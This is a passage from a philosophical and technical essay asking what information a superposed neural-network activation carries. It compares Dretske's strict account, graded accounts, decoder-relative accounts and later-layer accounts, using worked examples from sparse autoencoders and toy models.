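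The lack of a principled threshold matters even to someone who cares little about knowledge. If 0.95 were enough and 0.94 were not, a tiny change in how often people write about wine could add or remove an activation's content without any change in the network.

### How a superposed activation falls short of certainty

Suppose a layer has no noise and its variables have finitely many possible values. Under Dretske's strict definition, the activation h then carries the information that fᵢ = a only if every combination f that has nonzero probability and satisfies Wf = h also has fᵢ = a. It does not matter how probable each combination is, so the content of an activation depends very little on the distribution. Two distributions that allow the same combinations give every activation the same content, unless one of them already makes some part of that content certain.

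In the one-neuron code, for instance, h = 1 carries the information that f₁ is active. But h = 0 carries only the information that the two variables have the same value, even when it is almost certain that neither is active.

The wine activation shows the drawback. If French, recipe and wine are again independent, each with probability p, the probability that the passage mentions wine given this activation is 1 − p. At p = 0.06 it is 0.94, the same as for the red ball. Making the variables rarer brings it closer to 1, but it stays below 1 as long as French recipes are possible. The activation still carries only "wine, or a French recipe" with certainty. Dretske gives a similar example with twins. If the boy coming through the door could be Johnny, you can't know by looking that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early.

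Large layers have far more possible collisions. In the earlier example, with 1,000 binary variables and 100 neurons that each have 256 distinguishable values, at least 2²⁰⁰ combinations share each activation on average. Suppose that each variable is active independently with probability 0.005, so that five are active on average. Fewer than one input in ten million then has more than 20 active variables. But every dense combination still has positive probability, so unless the encoder happens to give the dense combinations different activations from the sparse ones, nearly every variable remains uncertain.

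Noise makes even the unambiguous activations uncertain. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to the one-neuron code, a value of exactly 1 no longer guarantees that f₁ is active. The value could also come from an input on which neither variable is active, combined with an unusually large error. Given a value of 1, the probability that f₁ is active is about 0.97 at p = 0.01 and above 0.999 at p = 0.5. The reading is less certain when the variables are rarer, because inputs on which neither is active are then much more common.

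Errors can also arise outside the equation h = Wf, because earlier layers may have computed the stored value wrongly. If the network classifies some Spanish passages as French, the activation does not carry the information that a passage is in French, even when the stored value can be recovered perfectly. By the xerox principle, it would carry that information only if the link from passage to stored value and the link from stored value to activation were both certain.

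Dretske can reply that some possibilities are too remote to count. He assigns them probability 0 by treating the circumstances that exclude them as fixed "channel conditions". When we read a voltmeter, for example, we ignore the possibility that its spring has suddenly turned to putty. But Scarantino points out that ordinary mistakes remain even if one accepts this. Children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so the bell does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door. A French recipe is likewise an ordinary input for a language model, so it is hard to dismiss as too remote to count.

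### Suppes's objection

The requirement of probability 1 leaves few ordinary signals with any interesting content, and Suppes argues in *Probability and information* that it should be dropped for this reason. In one of his examples, a lawyer's office may have information about where he is even if it knows only that he was due to fly into New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that were not there, but Suppes says it would be absurd to conclude that experiments with them convey no information.

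He thinks continuous quantities raise an even more serious problem. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have developed a theory of measurement error, and in precise work they report a standard error with each estimate. Some errors have no identifiable cause and persist whatever the experimenter does. Dretske had written that someone who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows what the pressure is. Suppes answers that this person knows at most the reading. Similarly, a layer that stores a quantity such as an image's brightness with limited precision could carry much information about the brightness without making any exact value certain.

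Suppes sees nothing paradoxical in Dretske's arguments about conjunctions and copies. In standard probability theory, two claims can each be probable while their conjunction is less so, and we do grow more doubtful of a conclusion as it depends on more premises. Imperfect copying leads to what he calls a "decay of information", which is what we expect in the real world. On this view, the figure of 0.37 for 100 readings correctly describes how uncertain they are when taken together.

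This seems right for someone who wants to describe what a layer stores. An engineer who learns that an activation makes wine 94% probable has learned something useful, and a theory on which the activation carries no information about wine in particular leaves that out. The bag and lottery examples show only that a high probability is not enough for knowledge. Dretske needed information to be sufficient for knowledge because he defined knowledge as belief that information causes. A theory of what an activation carries doesn't need that requirement. Dropping it also removes the need for a threshold, as long as the theory gives the probabilities themselves and does not sort them into "carried" and "not carried".

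### Information by degrees

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. He studies games in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then chooses an act. The signals start without meaning and acquire it as the players learn or evolve to use them.

*Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains that the probabilities of the states given the signal differ from their probabilities without it because of the sender's dispositions, including any imperfections in perception or in making the signal. In a neural network, the weights play this role. The states have their own probabilities, which do not depend on the signal.

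For each possible state, he counts bits in the way already used for single activations:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

The amount is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes the state less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. For Skyrms, the content of the signal is the list of these amounts, one for each state. *The flow of information in signaling games* describes this as a generalisation of the philosophers' notion of propositional content. The older notion only distinguishes the states a signal rules out from those it leaves open, while Skyrms's list also records how much the signal changes the probability of each open state.

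Scarantino argues that the changes alone are not enough, because someone who receives a signal also wants to know how probable each state now is. A signal can greatly raise the probability of something that remains very unlikely. His own definition of content therefore includes both the change and the resulting probability. The wine activation at p = 0.06 shows why both are needed:

| Claim about the passage | Probability before | Probability given h | Change (bits) |
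|---|---|---|---|
| It mentions wine | 0.06 | 0.94 | +3.97 |
| It is a French recipe | 0.0036 | 0.06 | +4.06 |
| It is in French | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The activation supports "French recipe" slightly more than "wine" if support is measured only by the change in probability, although "wine" is now almost sixteen times as probable as "French recipe". The activation gives no information about whether the passage is in French, because the rise in the probability of a French recipe exactly cancels the fall in the probability of other French text.

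The graded theories differ on whether accidental correlations carry information. Scarantino holds that they do. If you know that all the coins in someone's pocket happen to be silver, you can infer that a coin is silver once you learn that it is in that pocket. He grants that such a correlation is unreliable, since putting a copper coin in the pocket would not turn it to silver.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea excludes such cases from what he calls exploitable correlational information. He requires a signal to raise the probability of a condition throughout some region, or to lower it throughout, for a single underlying reason. This keeps much of Dretske's demand for a lawful connection without requiring certainty. A network that learned the connection from some examples could rely on it in new ones from the same region. But if a rare spelling happens to occur only in the training passages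 about wine, an activation that responds to the spelling carries no exploitable information about wine, however strong the correlation.

Graded theories also give up the rule that a signal can carry information only about what is true. Scarantino's example is an eagle alarm call, which makes it more probable that an eagle is near even when none is. Likewise, the activation carries positive information about wine even when the passage is a French recipe. Scarantino argues that such a signal is still not false, because it does raise the probability. A graded theory therefore does not explain how an activation could *misrepresent* a recipe as wine. It also leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, since the activation supports both alternatives.

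### Whether grading gives the distribution a larger role

The formula for the amount of information contains the probability of the state before the signal. It may therefore seem that a graded theory concedes the main point to someone who says that content depends on an assumed prior. For a layer without noise, one can separate what the weights contribute from what the distribution contributes. By Bayes' theorem,

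log₂ [P(f | h) / P(f)] = log₂ [P(h | f) / P(h)].

The encoder produces exactly one activation for each combination, so P(h | f) is 1 if Wf = h and 0 otherwise. Every possible combination that fits the activation therefore receives the same amount of support, −log₂ P(h), and the activation rules out every other. In the wine example, P(h) = p(1 − p), so at p = 0.06 the combinations "wine alone" and "French and recipe, without wine" each gain 4.15 bits. (The amounts in the table differ slightly because each of its claims covers several combinations.)

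The activation therefore does not change the odds between these two combinations. The distribution also determines how many bits the activation conveys, which is 6.66 at p = 0.01, 4.15 at p = 0.06, and 2 at p = 0.5.

So grading makes content more sensitive to the distribution. On Dretske's strict definition, the content of this activation is "wine, or a French recipe" at all three values of p. On a graded theory, the content changes whenever p does, because both the probability of each alternative and the amount of information conveyed change. The strict theory makes content robust but often leaves it disjunctive, while graded theories can favour a particular reading only by making content depend on exact frequencies.

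A defender of the objective view can accept all this and still deny that it involves anyone's assumptions. The P in the formula is the real probability of each combination, whereas a prior consists of the probabilities that a decoder *assigns*. Similarly, the share of positive medical test results that are correct depends on how common the disease actually is among the people who take the test, whatever their doctors believe.

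The same holds for the layer. Suppose the true value of p is 0.06, and one decoder uses this value while another uses 0.5. Given the activation, the first assigns wine a probability of 0.94 and the second a probability of 0.5. In a large sample of inputs that produce this activation, about 94% would mention wine. The second decoder's probability is therefore wrong, whether or not anyone collects such a sample.

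This reply works only if P is a feature of the world, and the graded theorists do not all interpret it that way. Shea relies on probabilities that exist in the world and have a natural basis. Scarantino interprets probabilities as degrees of rational support relative to background data, which an actual receiver may not have. He holds that the information is objective once the signal and the data are fixed, much as a tree is objectively climbable for a given squirrel. But two receivers with different data can get different information from the same signal without either being wrong. He accepts that this makes information mind-dependent in a sense Dretske wanted to avoid.

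Someone who thinks the real distribution alone fixes content can use Scarantino's measure, but has to reject his account of the probabilities in it. They must also say which distribution is the real one. The wine activation may come from French recipes 6% of the time across all the texts the network processes, and 100% of the time in a French cookery library. Both percentages are facts about real inputs and don't depend on any decoder's beliefs, but they give the same activation different graded contents.

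## The view that content depends on what the decoder assumes

The French cookery library and the full range of texts that a network processes are both real, but they give the wine activation different graded contents. One response is the decoder-relative view, which holds that an activation has content only given what some decoder assumes. On this view, we should ask which decoder is reading the activation instead of which distribution belongs to it.

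### What Paul Revere learned from the lanterns

Information theory supports this view. *Memory and the Computational Brain* (Gallistel and King, 2010) uses a story from the American Revolution to explain Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from which mutual information comes. Paul Revere waits across the water for a signal from a church tower. His friend will hang one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea.

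Shannon measured the information communicated as the receiver's uncertainty before the signal minus the uncertainty after it. If Revere thinks the two routes are equally likely, the lanterns give him one bit. If he thinks the land route has a one in ten chance, they give him 0.15 bits when he sees the two lanterns he expected and 3.32 bits when he sees one, for an average of 0.47 bits. The tower, lanterns and code are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from his prior.

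Gallistel and King conclude that the amount of information a signal communicates is not an objective property of the signal. They call this subjectivity "deeply unsettling" and add that it matches ordinary experience, since telling people something obvious communicates nothing to them.

The receiver also has to know the possible messages and the code. If Revere did not know which routes the army could take, or had forgotten what one lantern meant, he would learn only how many lanterns his friend had hung. Similarly, someone who decodes a layer needs a list of variables, the weights W and some expectation about which combinations occur, none of which are contained in the activation.

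A decoder can rely on a prior without representing probabilities explicitly. Gallistel and King note that some researchers deny that even brains represent probabilities. But they also allow that a system's prior knowledge can be implicit in its structure, as when engineers build a measuring device for the range of temperatures that a liquid will actually have. Similarly, the ReLU decoder for the one-neuron code h = f₁ − f₂ contains no table of probabilities, but its estimate of f₁ is 0 whenever h is 0, which is a good estimate only if f₁ and f₂ are rarely active together.

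### Belief mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call the corresponding quantity belief mutual information. If Q stands for the probabilities that a decoder assigns, it is

I_Q(fᵢ; h) = H_Q(fᵢ) − H_Q(fᵢ | h).

This has the same form as ordinary mutual information, but all its probabilities, including that of each activation, come from the decoder's assumptions rather than from real frequencies.

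Suppose two decoders know the weights of the one-neuron code. One assumes that each variable is active with probability 0.01, and the other assumes 0.5. The belief mutual information between f₁ and h is 0.079 bits for the first decoder and 0.5 bits for the second, whatever inputs the network receives. Only the first takes h = 0 to mean that neither variable is active. If content is relative to the decoder, no further fact determines which decoder has read the activation correctly.

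Belief mutual information measures how much more certain a receiver becomes, and a receiver can become more certain of something false. Suppose Revere thinks the routes equally likely but has the code backwards. Two lanterns still reduce his uncertainty by a full bit, just as they would if he had the code right, but he concludes that the British are coming by land. Pimentel and Cotterell construct a similar case, in which an agent expects two unrelated variables to match. Observing one then gives the agent positive belief mutual information about the other, although their true mutual information is zero. They prefer a measure that scores an agent's beliefs against the true distribution.

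### How a sparsity penalty becomes a prior

The decoder-relative view matters in practice because real decoders of superposed activations make assumptions about probability. One can derive these assumptions from the formulas that researchers use to train or run the decoders.

The derivation comes from work on vision. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied image codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so that the elements overlap, as directions do in superposition. They looked for elements that could reproduce each image with only a few active. In *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, Olshausen (1996) shows that this amounts to assuming a prior, an interpretation he credits to Harpur and Prager. The argument below uses this report's notation, with activations in place of images.

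1. Suppose that h equals Wf plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² on each neuron. The probability density of h given f is then proportional to exp(−‖h − Wf‖² / 2σ²).
2. Suppose that the variables are independent and that each has a density proportional to exp(−βg(fᵢ)). Here g is a penalty function that grows as fᵢ moves away from zero, and β sets how strongly the prior favours small penalties.
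3. By Bayes' theorem, the density of f given h is proportional to the product of these two expressions.
4. Taking the negative logarithm of the product and multiplying by 2σ² gives, apart from a constant that does not depend on f,

‖h − Wf‖² + λ Σᵢ g(fᵢ), with λ = 2σ²β.

So the list that minimises squared error plus the penalty is also the most probable list under that prior.

If g(fᵢ) is |fᵢ|, the penalty is the L1 penalty in the sparse optimisation problem given earlier, and the prior for each variable is a Laplace distribution. Its density is (β/2)exp(−β|fᵢ|), which has a sharp peak at zero and an average magnitude of 1/β. If a ReLU prevents negative values, only the positive half of this distribution remains. The penalty fᵢ² gives a Gaussian prior, and log(1 + fᵢ²), which Olshausen also lists, gives a Cauchy prior when β is 1. Very large values are still rare under a Cauchy prior, but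 they are much more likely than under the other two.

In Olshausen's description of the case with more elements than dimensions, the lists that reproduce the input exactly lie along the top of a ridge, where the first factor in the product is equally high everywhere. The data therefore fit all of these lists equally well, and the prior determines which point near the top is most probable.

The same λ can stand for different beliefs. A value of 0.2 could mean a noise variance of 0.1 with β = 1, or a noise variance of 0.01 with β = 10. Both pairs produce the same estimate of f but different confidence in it.

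A larger gap separates an L1 penalty from a belief in sparsity. A Laplace distribution is continuous, so it gives zero probability to a variable being *exactly* zero. Someone who held this prior would expect all 1,000 variables to be active on every input, most of them weakly, and by the result of Wu and Verdú described earlier, 100 neurons would be too few to recover them. The output contains zeros because the procedure reports only the single most probable list, and the prior's sharp peak puts many of that list's entries exactly at zero. Someone who holds the decoder-relative view must therefore say whether an activation's content is the decoder's best estimate or the full probability distribution behind it. Under a Laplace prior, the estimate can be sparse and definite while the distribution leaves most variables uncertain.

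### What different sparse autoencoders assume

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to several kinds of SAE. An SAE gives each of its learned directions a value, called a latent, which researchers interpret as an estimate of a variable. An L1 penalty implies a prior in which the latents are independent and all have the same Laplace distribution.

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number s of latents active on every input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Lubana and colleagues show that this corresponds to a prior on which every set of s latents is equally likely and the active values are spread evenly over some range. With 1,000 latents and s = 5, each of the roughly 8.25 trillion sets has the same prior probability, so French and recipe are no more likely to occur together than any other pair. An input with four or six active latents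 has probability zero. The latents are also no longer independent, because once five are active, no others can be.

Other designs let the number of active latents vary between inputs. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the *average* number over a batch, and a JumpReLU SAE is trained with a penalty for each active latent, whatever its size. But the training objectives of all four designs sum over the positions in a passage, so the implied prior treats the latents at one word as independent of those at the word before. Expected sparsity under this prior is also the same at the start of a passage as at the end, which conflicts with what Lubana and colleagues measured in language models.

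The derivation leaves out the requirement that an SAE compute its latents in a single pass through a simple function, so a trained SAE may not output the most probable list under its implied prior. Treating its output as a Bayesian estimate is therefore an idealisation, though the choice of penalty still affects which lists the SAE favours.

### Two researchers and one activation

These assumptions can lead to completely different readings. Suppose three neurons store five variables. The first three variables have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The fourth and fifth have the directions (0.90, −0.32, 0.29) and (−0.32, 0.90, 0.29). All five directions have length 1, to within rounding.

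Setting each of the first three variables to 1 reproduces the activation (1, 1, 1), and so does setting the fourth and fifth to 1.73 each. A researcher who uses a very small L1 penalty prefers the first reading, because its values add up to 3, while those of the second add up to 3.46. A researcher who assumes that exactly two variables are active must choose the second, because no other pair fits. Both researchers use the same weights and reproduce the activation almost perfectly, but their readings have no active variables in common.

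More data might resolve such disagreements. Olshausen suggests adjusting β to fit the data, and he shows that maximising the average log-probability of the data brings the model's distribution as close as possible to the real one, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. This treats the prior as a hypothesis that can be more or less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neither of two decoders can be mistaken.

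But the data are the activations, while a prior concerns the variables behind them. In the one-neuron code, p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 give the same frequencies: h is 1 on 0.99% of inputs, −1 on another 0.99%, and 0 on the remaining 98.02%. A decoder that assumes p = 0.01 reads h = 0 as "neither", one that assumes p = 0.99 reads it as "both", and no number of activations could show which is right.

Settling the matter requires looking at the inputs. This is easy for a variable such as whether a passage mentions wine, because people can read the passages and count. It is harder for an SAE latent, because researchers usually work out what a latent stands for from the passages on which it is active, and the SAE's assumptions helped determine which passages those are. The decoder-relative view is most plausible here, since the decoder partly defines the variable it is used to find.

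### Brette's criticism of neural coding

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they say that a neuron "encodes" a stimulus. They usually mean that the neuron's response, such as the number of times it fires, varies with something they varied in an experiment. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects that such a code depends on details of the experiment that the response itself does not contain.

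The wine activation shows how this could happen in a language model. Suppose one team tests the layer only on English passages, finds that the activation occurs only when a passage mentions wine, and reports that it encodes wine. Another team uses recipes in several languages, none of which mentions wine, and reports that the same activation encodes French recipes. Each report is accurate for its own experiment. But the neuron values don't indicate which passages a team left out, so someone with only the activation could not tell which report to apply.

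In *Neural coding*, a reply to critics, Brette (2019) asks for whom a neuron's response is information. An experimenter who has chosen the stimulus can treat the neuron's firing as a sign of it, but for the animal the firing is simply activity in its own brain. Brette endorses Mirski and Bickhard's point that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows the signal, what it encodes, and how the two are related. A theory of how minds come to know about the world therefore cannot begin with codes that the brain reads, because it would assume the knowledge it was meant to explain.

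Two of Brette's commentators, Schultz and Gava, defined neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity, but denied that the firing of heart cells encodes running speed. Brette answers that their definition does not explain why this relation is not a code. The heart beats faster when someone runs, but a person who sees only the heart rate needs to know that the runner is not ill or frightened before inferring a speed.

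This criticism supports the decoder-relative view only in part. It shows that an experimenter who reports what an activation encodes should also report the conditions under which it does so. But a response can have content even if it depends on conditions it does not indicate, just as a voltmeter can indicate the voltage without also indicating that its spring is intact. Brette also thinks that brains do not literally decode at all, because a decoder turns a signal back into the original message and brains do not do this. He therefore does not hold that the brain decodes its activity using a prior of its own.

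### What remains without a prior

The main objection to the decoder-relative view is that what a signal carries is different from what someone can learn from it. If Revere forgot the code, the number of lanterns would still depend on the army's route, and a companion who remembered the code could still read it. Gallistel and King draw this distinction themselves. They call the mutual information between the source and the received signal an objective property of the two, which can be specified without knowing anything about the receiver. They write that it sets an upper limit on the information a receiver could in principle get.

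The limit does not apply to belief mutual information. If the army really chose the sea route nine times in ten but Revere thought both routes equally likely, he would, by his own reckoning, gain one bit from a signal that carried only 0.47 bits. So the limit must concern what a receiver can *correctly* learn, which already depends on the real probabilities.

A defender of the decoder-relative view can reply that the supposedly objective amount of information is also calculated from a probability distribution. Without one, the number of bits the activation carries about any particular variable is undefined.

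One might hope to find at least a prior-free measure of how strongly the activation supports wine. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the activation is if the passage mentions wine with how probable it is if the passage does not. Suppose again that French, recipe and wine are independent, each with probability p. If wine is present, the activation occurs only when French and recipe are both absent, which has probability (1 − p)². If wine is absent, it occurs only when both are present, which has probability p². The ratio is therefore

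((1 − p)/p)²,

or about 245 at p = 0.06 and exactly 1 at p = 0.5. The strength of the evidence for wine depends on how common French and recipes are, and p = 0.5 is as much an assumption as any other value.

A channel's capacity does not depend on a particular prior, because Shannon defined it as the largest mutual information that any input distribution could produce. The one-neuron code with values 0 and 1 has three distinguishable activations, so its capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But capacity measures how much the layer could transmit about whole combinations. It does not determine how much information a given activation carries about wine, so the reply is right about the amounts that matter here.

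This view is wrong if it means that an activation has no content without a prior. In the one-neuron code, h = 1 means that f₁ is active under every prior that allows this activation, so two decoders can disagree about that only if one of them has made a mistake. The wine activation also has the same content under Dretske's strict definition, "wine, or a French recipe", for every value of p.

These readings still depend on the admissible set. If the variables could also be −1, h = 1 would no longer determine f₁ and f₂, because f₁ = 0 and f₂ = −1 would produce it too. But the readings do not therefore depend on the decoder's choice. Whether a passage is in French is a yes-or-no question by definition, and a limit on how many variables can be active is a claim about the inputs that is true or false whatever the decoder assumes.

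In a large layer, however, the content that holds under every prior may be a very long list of alternatives. The earlier example with 1,000 variables and 100 neurons showed that an activation can leave the value of nearly every variable undetermined if every dense combination is possible. Researchers who use SAEs make much more specific claims, such as that three named latents are active with particular values. In such a layer, those claims depend almost entirely on which combinations the decoder treats as improbable.

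Even so, needing a distribution to fix the content does not mean that the decoder's distribution is the one that fixes it. Similarly, a doctor's beliefs do not determine how many positive test results are correct. If Revere had the code backwards, he would have misread the lanterns, and their content would have stayed the same. A decoder that is wrong about how often people write about wine also seems to be making an ordinary mistake, as long as there is a definite fact about how often they do. To show that this is not a mistake, a defender of the decoder-relative view would have to argue that there is no good reason to choose one real distribution over the others to fix the activation's content.

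## The view that the network's own later layers fix the content

On the third view, the layers after an activation determine what information it carries. Information is still relative to a receiver, as on the decoder-relative view, but the receiver is now part of the network itself. The weights of these layers are fixed once training ends, so the layers respond to a given activation in the same way whatever a researcher assumes about the inputs. Anyone can examine them, and what they can do with the activation is an objective fact.

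In *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, Rathkopf defends this view for animal neurons. He asks what neuroscientists mean when they report that a neuron transmits a certain number of bits per second.

### A motor neuron that cannot distinguish two signals

Rathkopf imagines a simple nocturnal animal. Its surroundings are bright half the time, dusky a quarter of the time and dark the remaining quarter. A sensory neuron has three states, α, β and γ, which match the three light levels perfectly. A motor neuron responds to the sensory neuron and controls the animal's movement.

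The uncertainty about the light level is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Knowing the state of the sensory neuron removes all of it, so the mutual information between light and neuron is 1.5 bits. If the motor neuron responds identically to β and γ, only two signals can affect the animal's movement, "α" and "β or γ". Each occurs half the time, so they carry 1 bit.

Rathkopf prefers to count β and γ as a single signal, so that the sensory neuron transmits 1 bit, rather than say that it transmits 1.5 bits and the animal uses only 1. He calls the correlation behind the other half bit *idle*. Light really does cause the difference between β and γ, but nothing in the animal exploits that difference. The direction of a person's hair likewise correlates with the wind, though nobody's brain relies on it. Crickets have fine hairs on their legs that move with air currents, and they use these to detect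 predators, so the direction of those hairs is a signal.

Rathkopf does not deny that the mutual information is 1.5 bits, but he objects that this number doesn't explain what the animal can do. A follower of Dretske could therefore accept every fact in the example and disagree with him only about which number to call the information that the neuron transmits.

The motor neuron, as the receiver, determines which differences between signals count, but the number of bits they carry still depends on how often each signal occurs. If the surroundings were bright 90% of the time, the two usable signals would carry only 0.47 bits.

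### The blowfly's H1 neuron

Rathkopf thinks that neuroscientists already count only usable bits. His main example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that researchers estimate transmits 81 bits per second. To get this kind of figure, they show the fly many different stimuli and measure how much the neuron's activity varies. They then subtract the variation that remains when they repeat a single stimulus, which is noise because the stimulus is the same each time.

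The result depends on the choice of stimuli, and experimenters can choose suitable ones for the fly's H1 neuron because they know what the fly uses it for. Lesion experiments showed that H1 tracks horizontal motion across the field of view. It connects to cells that control horizontal turning, and there is only one H1 for each eye. When the fly makes a precise horizontal correction in flight, experimenters can be confident that H1's signals caused it. Rathkopf concludes that the number of bits depends on how the flight system uses the neuron.

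The example is good evidence about which correlations are worth measuring, but weaker evidence that the receiver changes the amount of information. Knowledge of the flight system helps experimenters choose the stimuli, but the calculation uses only the stimuli and the neuron's responses. If someone cut H1's connection to the turning cells and H1 went on responding as before, the same calculation would still give 81 bits per second. Rathkopf could say that those bits had become idle, but the amount would be the same.

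### Relative to a receiver, but not subjective

Gallistel and King were troubled by the idea that the amount of information depends on what the receiver already knows. Rathkopf shares their worry but blames it on examples with human receivers. Suppose a politician picks one of four prepared speeches at random. The speechwriter gains exactly two bits when she recognises the speech, while most of the audience gain far more because they know less beforehand. A motor neuron has no such knowledge, and it affects the calculation only through the signals it responds to differently.

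His definition therefore replaces the agent in other definitions with a mechanism. A signal conveys information if its pattern correlates with something biologically important to the organism and the organism has a receiver mechanism whose function is to exploit that correlation. The receiver does not need the knowledge of a code that Brette thought an interpreter must have. In a network, the weights of a later layer already produce a particular response to each activation.

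Different receivers can still get different amounts of information from the same signal. In *What kind of information is brain information?*, Rathkopf describes a picture file in which terrorists have hidden a message. The file might contain 2 Mb for the modem that downloads it and 1 bit for an attacker who only needs to know whether to attack or wait. Both figures are correct, and each describes what a particular receiver can do with the file.

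Fresco (2021), in *Information, Cognition, and Objectivity*, defends a weaker requirement. He argues that informational descriptions can explain how brains work even if information depends on minds, as long as it depends on the responses of *normal* receivers. Similarly, on one common account of colour, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light, and someone with a visual disorder can be wrong about its colour. For a network, the normal receivers would presumably be the later layers trained together with the encoder.

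Fresco also accepts a kind of objectivity that comes from Karl Popper. *Objective information, intersubjectivity, and Popper's three worlds* (2021) explains that mind-dependent information can be objective when people agree on it. This helps less here, because every researcher in a field might use the same sparse autoencoder and agree on its readings while the network's later layers used the activations differently.

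### From usable bits to content

As Rathkopf insists, a number of bits does not specify what a signal means. His view must be combined with a theory of representation to yield a view about *content*. The natural candidates are teleological theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

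Suppose that the wine activation makes words such as "vintage" more likely in the network's output, and that the later layers learned this response from passages about wine. Under a teleological theory, the activation can then count as representing wine. When a French recipe produces the same activation, the later layers respond as if the passage were about wine, and the network has made an error. The main attraction of the view is that it can explain such an error, which neither Dretske's strict definition nor the graded theories could do. This explanation depends on the claim that later layers have functions.

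### The ReLU autoencoder as a reader

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the only later layer is the output layer. It computes

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here f̂ is the list of estimates, and b contains one learned constant, or bias, for each variable. The layer reads out each variable along the direction that stores it. This layer contains no prior probabilities, but training adjusted W and b to keep the average error small on sparse inputs. Elhage and colleagues split that average into separate terms for inputs with no active variable, one, two and so on. As active variables become very rare, the terms for zero and one active variable dominate, so training does little to reduce errors on inputs with two or more.

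"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can store five sparse variables in two neurons by arranging their directions as a pentagon. Suppose the pentagon is regular and the directions have length 1 and are numbered in order. If variable 1 is 1 and the others are 0, the readouts of variables 2 and 5 are 0.31, and those of variables 3 and 4 are −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to 0. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU also removes the readouts of variables 2 and 5, but it lowers the estimate of variable 1 from 1 to 0.69.

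If variables 1 and 3 both have the value 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 2. Variable 2 alone, with the value 0.62, would produce the same activation. In both cases, the output layer gives 0.31 for variable 2 and 0 for all the others. Its weights and bias therefore have the same effect as an assumption that variables 1 and 3 do not occur together.

The one-neuron code h = f₁ − f₂ shows how the bias could reflect the input frequencies. Without a bias, the decoder is the ReLU decoder of Shi and colleagues, which always decodes h = 0 as "neither feature is active", even at p = 0.9, where h = 0 almost always occurs because both are active.

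Now keep the two directions at 1 and −1, and let training choose a bias b between 0 and 1 for the estimate ReLU(h + b) of f₁. This estimate is too high by b whenever f₂ is inactive, too low by 1 − b when both variables are active, and correct when only f₂ is active. The expected squared error is therefore

(1 − p)b² + p²(1 − b)²,

which is smallest at b = p²/(1 − p + p²).

| p | P(both active), given h = 0 | Best bias | Information about f₁ in h (bits) | Information about f₁ in ReLU(h), no bias (bits) |
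|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.391 | 0.014 |

The best bias rises with p, so someone who knew how the network was built could work out p from b. But the bias is not simply the probability of "both". At p = 0.5 it is only 0.33, because the same constant also raises the estimate when h = 1, where no correction is needed. A reader's bias can therefore depend on how often its inputs occur even if its estimates differ from an ideal decoder's.

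The last column repeats Rathkopf's calculation for a single output neuron. Without a bias, ReLU(h) is 0 for both h = 0 and h = −1, so two of the three activations produce the same output. This loses almost no information when the variables are rare, but at p = 0.9 it loses nearly all of the information about f₁. A small positive bias would give the three activations different outputs.

### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

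Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) examined a trained reader in more detail in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Their network receives 100 variables, each of which is zero with probability 0.98 and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. It must output the ReLU of every variable but has only 50 neurons between input and output. These neurons also apply a ReLU, so the linear model h = Wf describes them only approximately.

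The solution depended on the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily, so ignoring some variables completely is no longer worthwhile. Every exponent above 2 that was tested had the same effect.

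In the fourth-power network, each variable strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 variables. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained output weights with an exact scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by only 15%. For a linear encoder, the pseudoinverse is the best linear readout when the variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variances. The form of this decoder therefore isn't specifically tied to sparsity.

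Sparsity helps explain why the outputs are too small. When a single variable is active and positive, its output is only about 0.81 times the correct value. Its neurons are also used for other variables, so it produces some unwanted output for inactive ones. On average, 98 of the 100 variables are inactive. Shrinking every output reduces these many small errors but causes a moderate error on the few active variables.

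Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested what the decoder responds to by taking the neuron values that one variable produced and placing them on the neurons that belong to another. For every pair of variables with the same number of neurons, the decoder's largest output was then the one for the second variable. The variable the decoder reports therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact values. Rathkopf wants this kind of fact about a receiver, and researchers can establish it directly in a small network.

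The two losses also make it difficult to derive an activation's content from input frequencies alone. Both networks received inputs from the same distribution, but only one learned to use all 100 variables. What a network learns to store and use therefore also depends on which errors training penalises. The input weights changed along with the output weights, so the comparison does not show two sets of output weights decoding the same activation differently.

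### Variables that no later layer uses

Correlations that a neural network does not use seem easy to find. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable one-layer network with random weights makes every pairwise AND of its inputs readable. For example, a linear readout of such a layer could detect that a passage is both French and a recipe, even though the network was never trained to compute this. Finding the same readout in a trained network would therefore not show that the network uses it.

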